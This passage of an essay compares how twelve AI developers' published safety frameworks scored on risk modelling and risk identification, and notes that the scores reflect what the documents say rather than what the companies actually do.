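Anthropic comes first overall because of its scores for treating and governing risks. On the two areas in the last column alone, it falls behind OpenAI and Meta, and xAI draws level with Google DeepMind. The ranking of companies, like the ranking of harms, depends on the weights.

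Almost all of the twelve companies were weak at risk modelling, which means working out the steps by which a model could lead to harm. Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, and the other ten scored between 4% and 29%. Meta had published scenarios for each outcome it wanted to prevent, and xAI had set out five steps in developing a biological or chemical weapon. All twelve scored 10% or less on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. A company using such a framework could easily miss a new consumer harm, because the harm wouldn't fit the categories it already monitors.

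The scores measure what companies put in their frameworks rather than what they do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well even if it broke its promises, and would score badly if it had good practices but didn't document them. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a report on its test results after committing to share them. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third, and based its standards on its own earlier proposal. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

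Low scores may be natural in such a young field, and a company could reasonably reply that aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. But a lack of accident records is a better excuse for poor estimates than for unexplained choices, because a developer doesn't need those records to explain why it tracks hacking but not fraud.

Some companies had begun to compare risks more systematically. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA defined risk as likelihood multiplied by severity and "observability". But none of the twelve companies had published probabilities or severity scores for its risk scenarios, or stated how large a chance of a given harm it would accept. Without those figures, outsiders cannot check whether the harms the companies prioritize are larger than the ones they don't.
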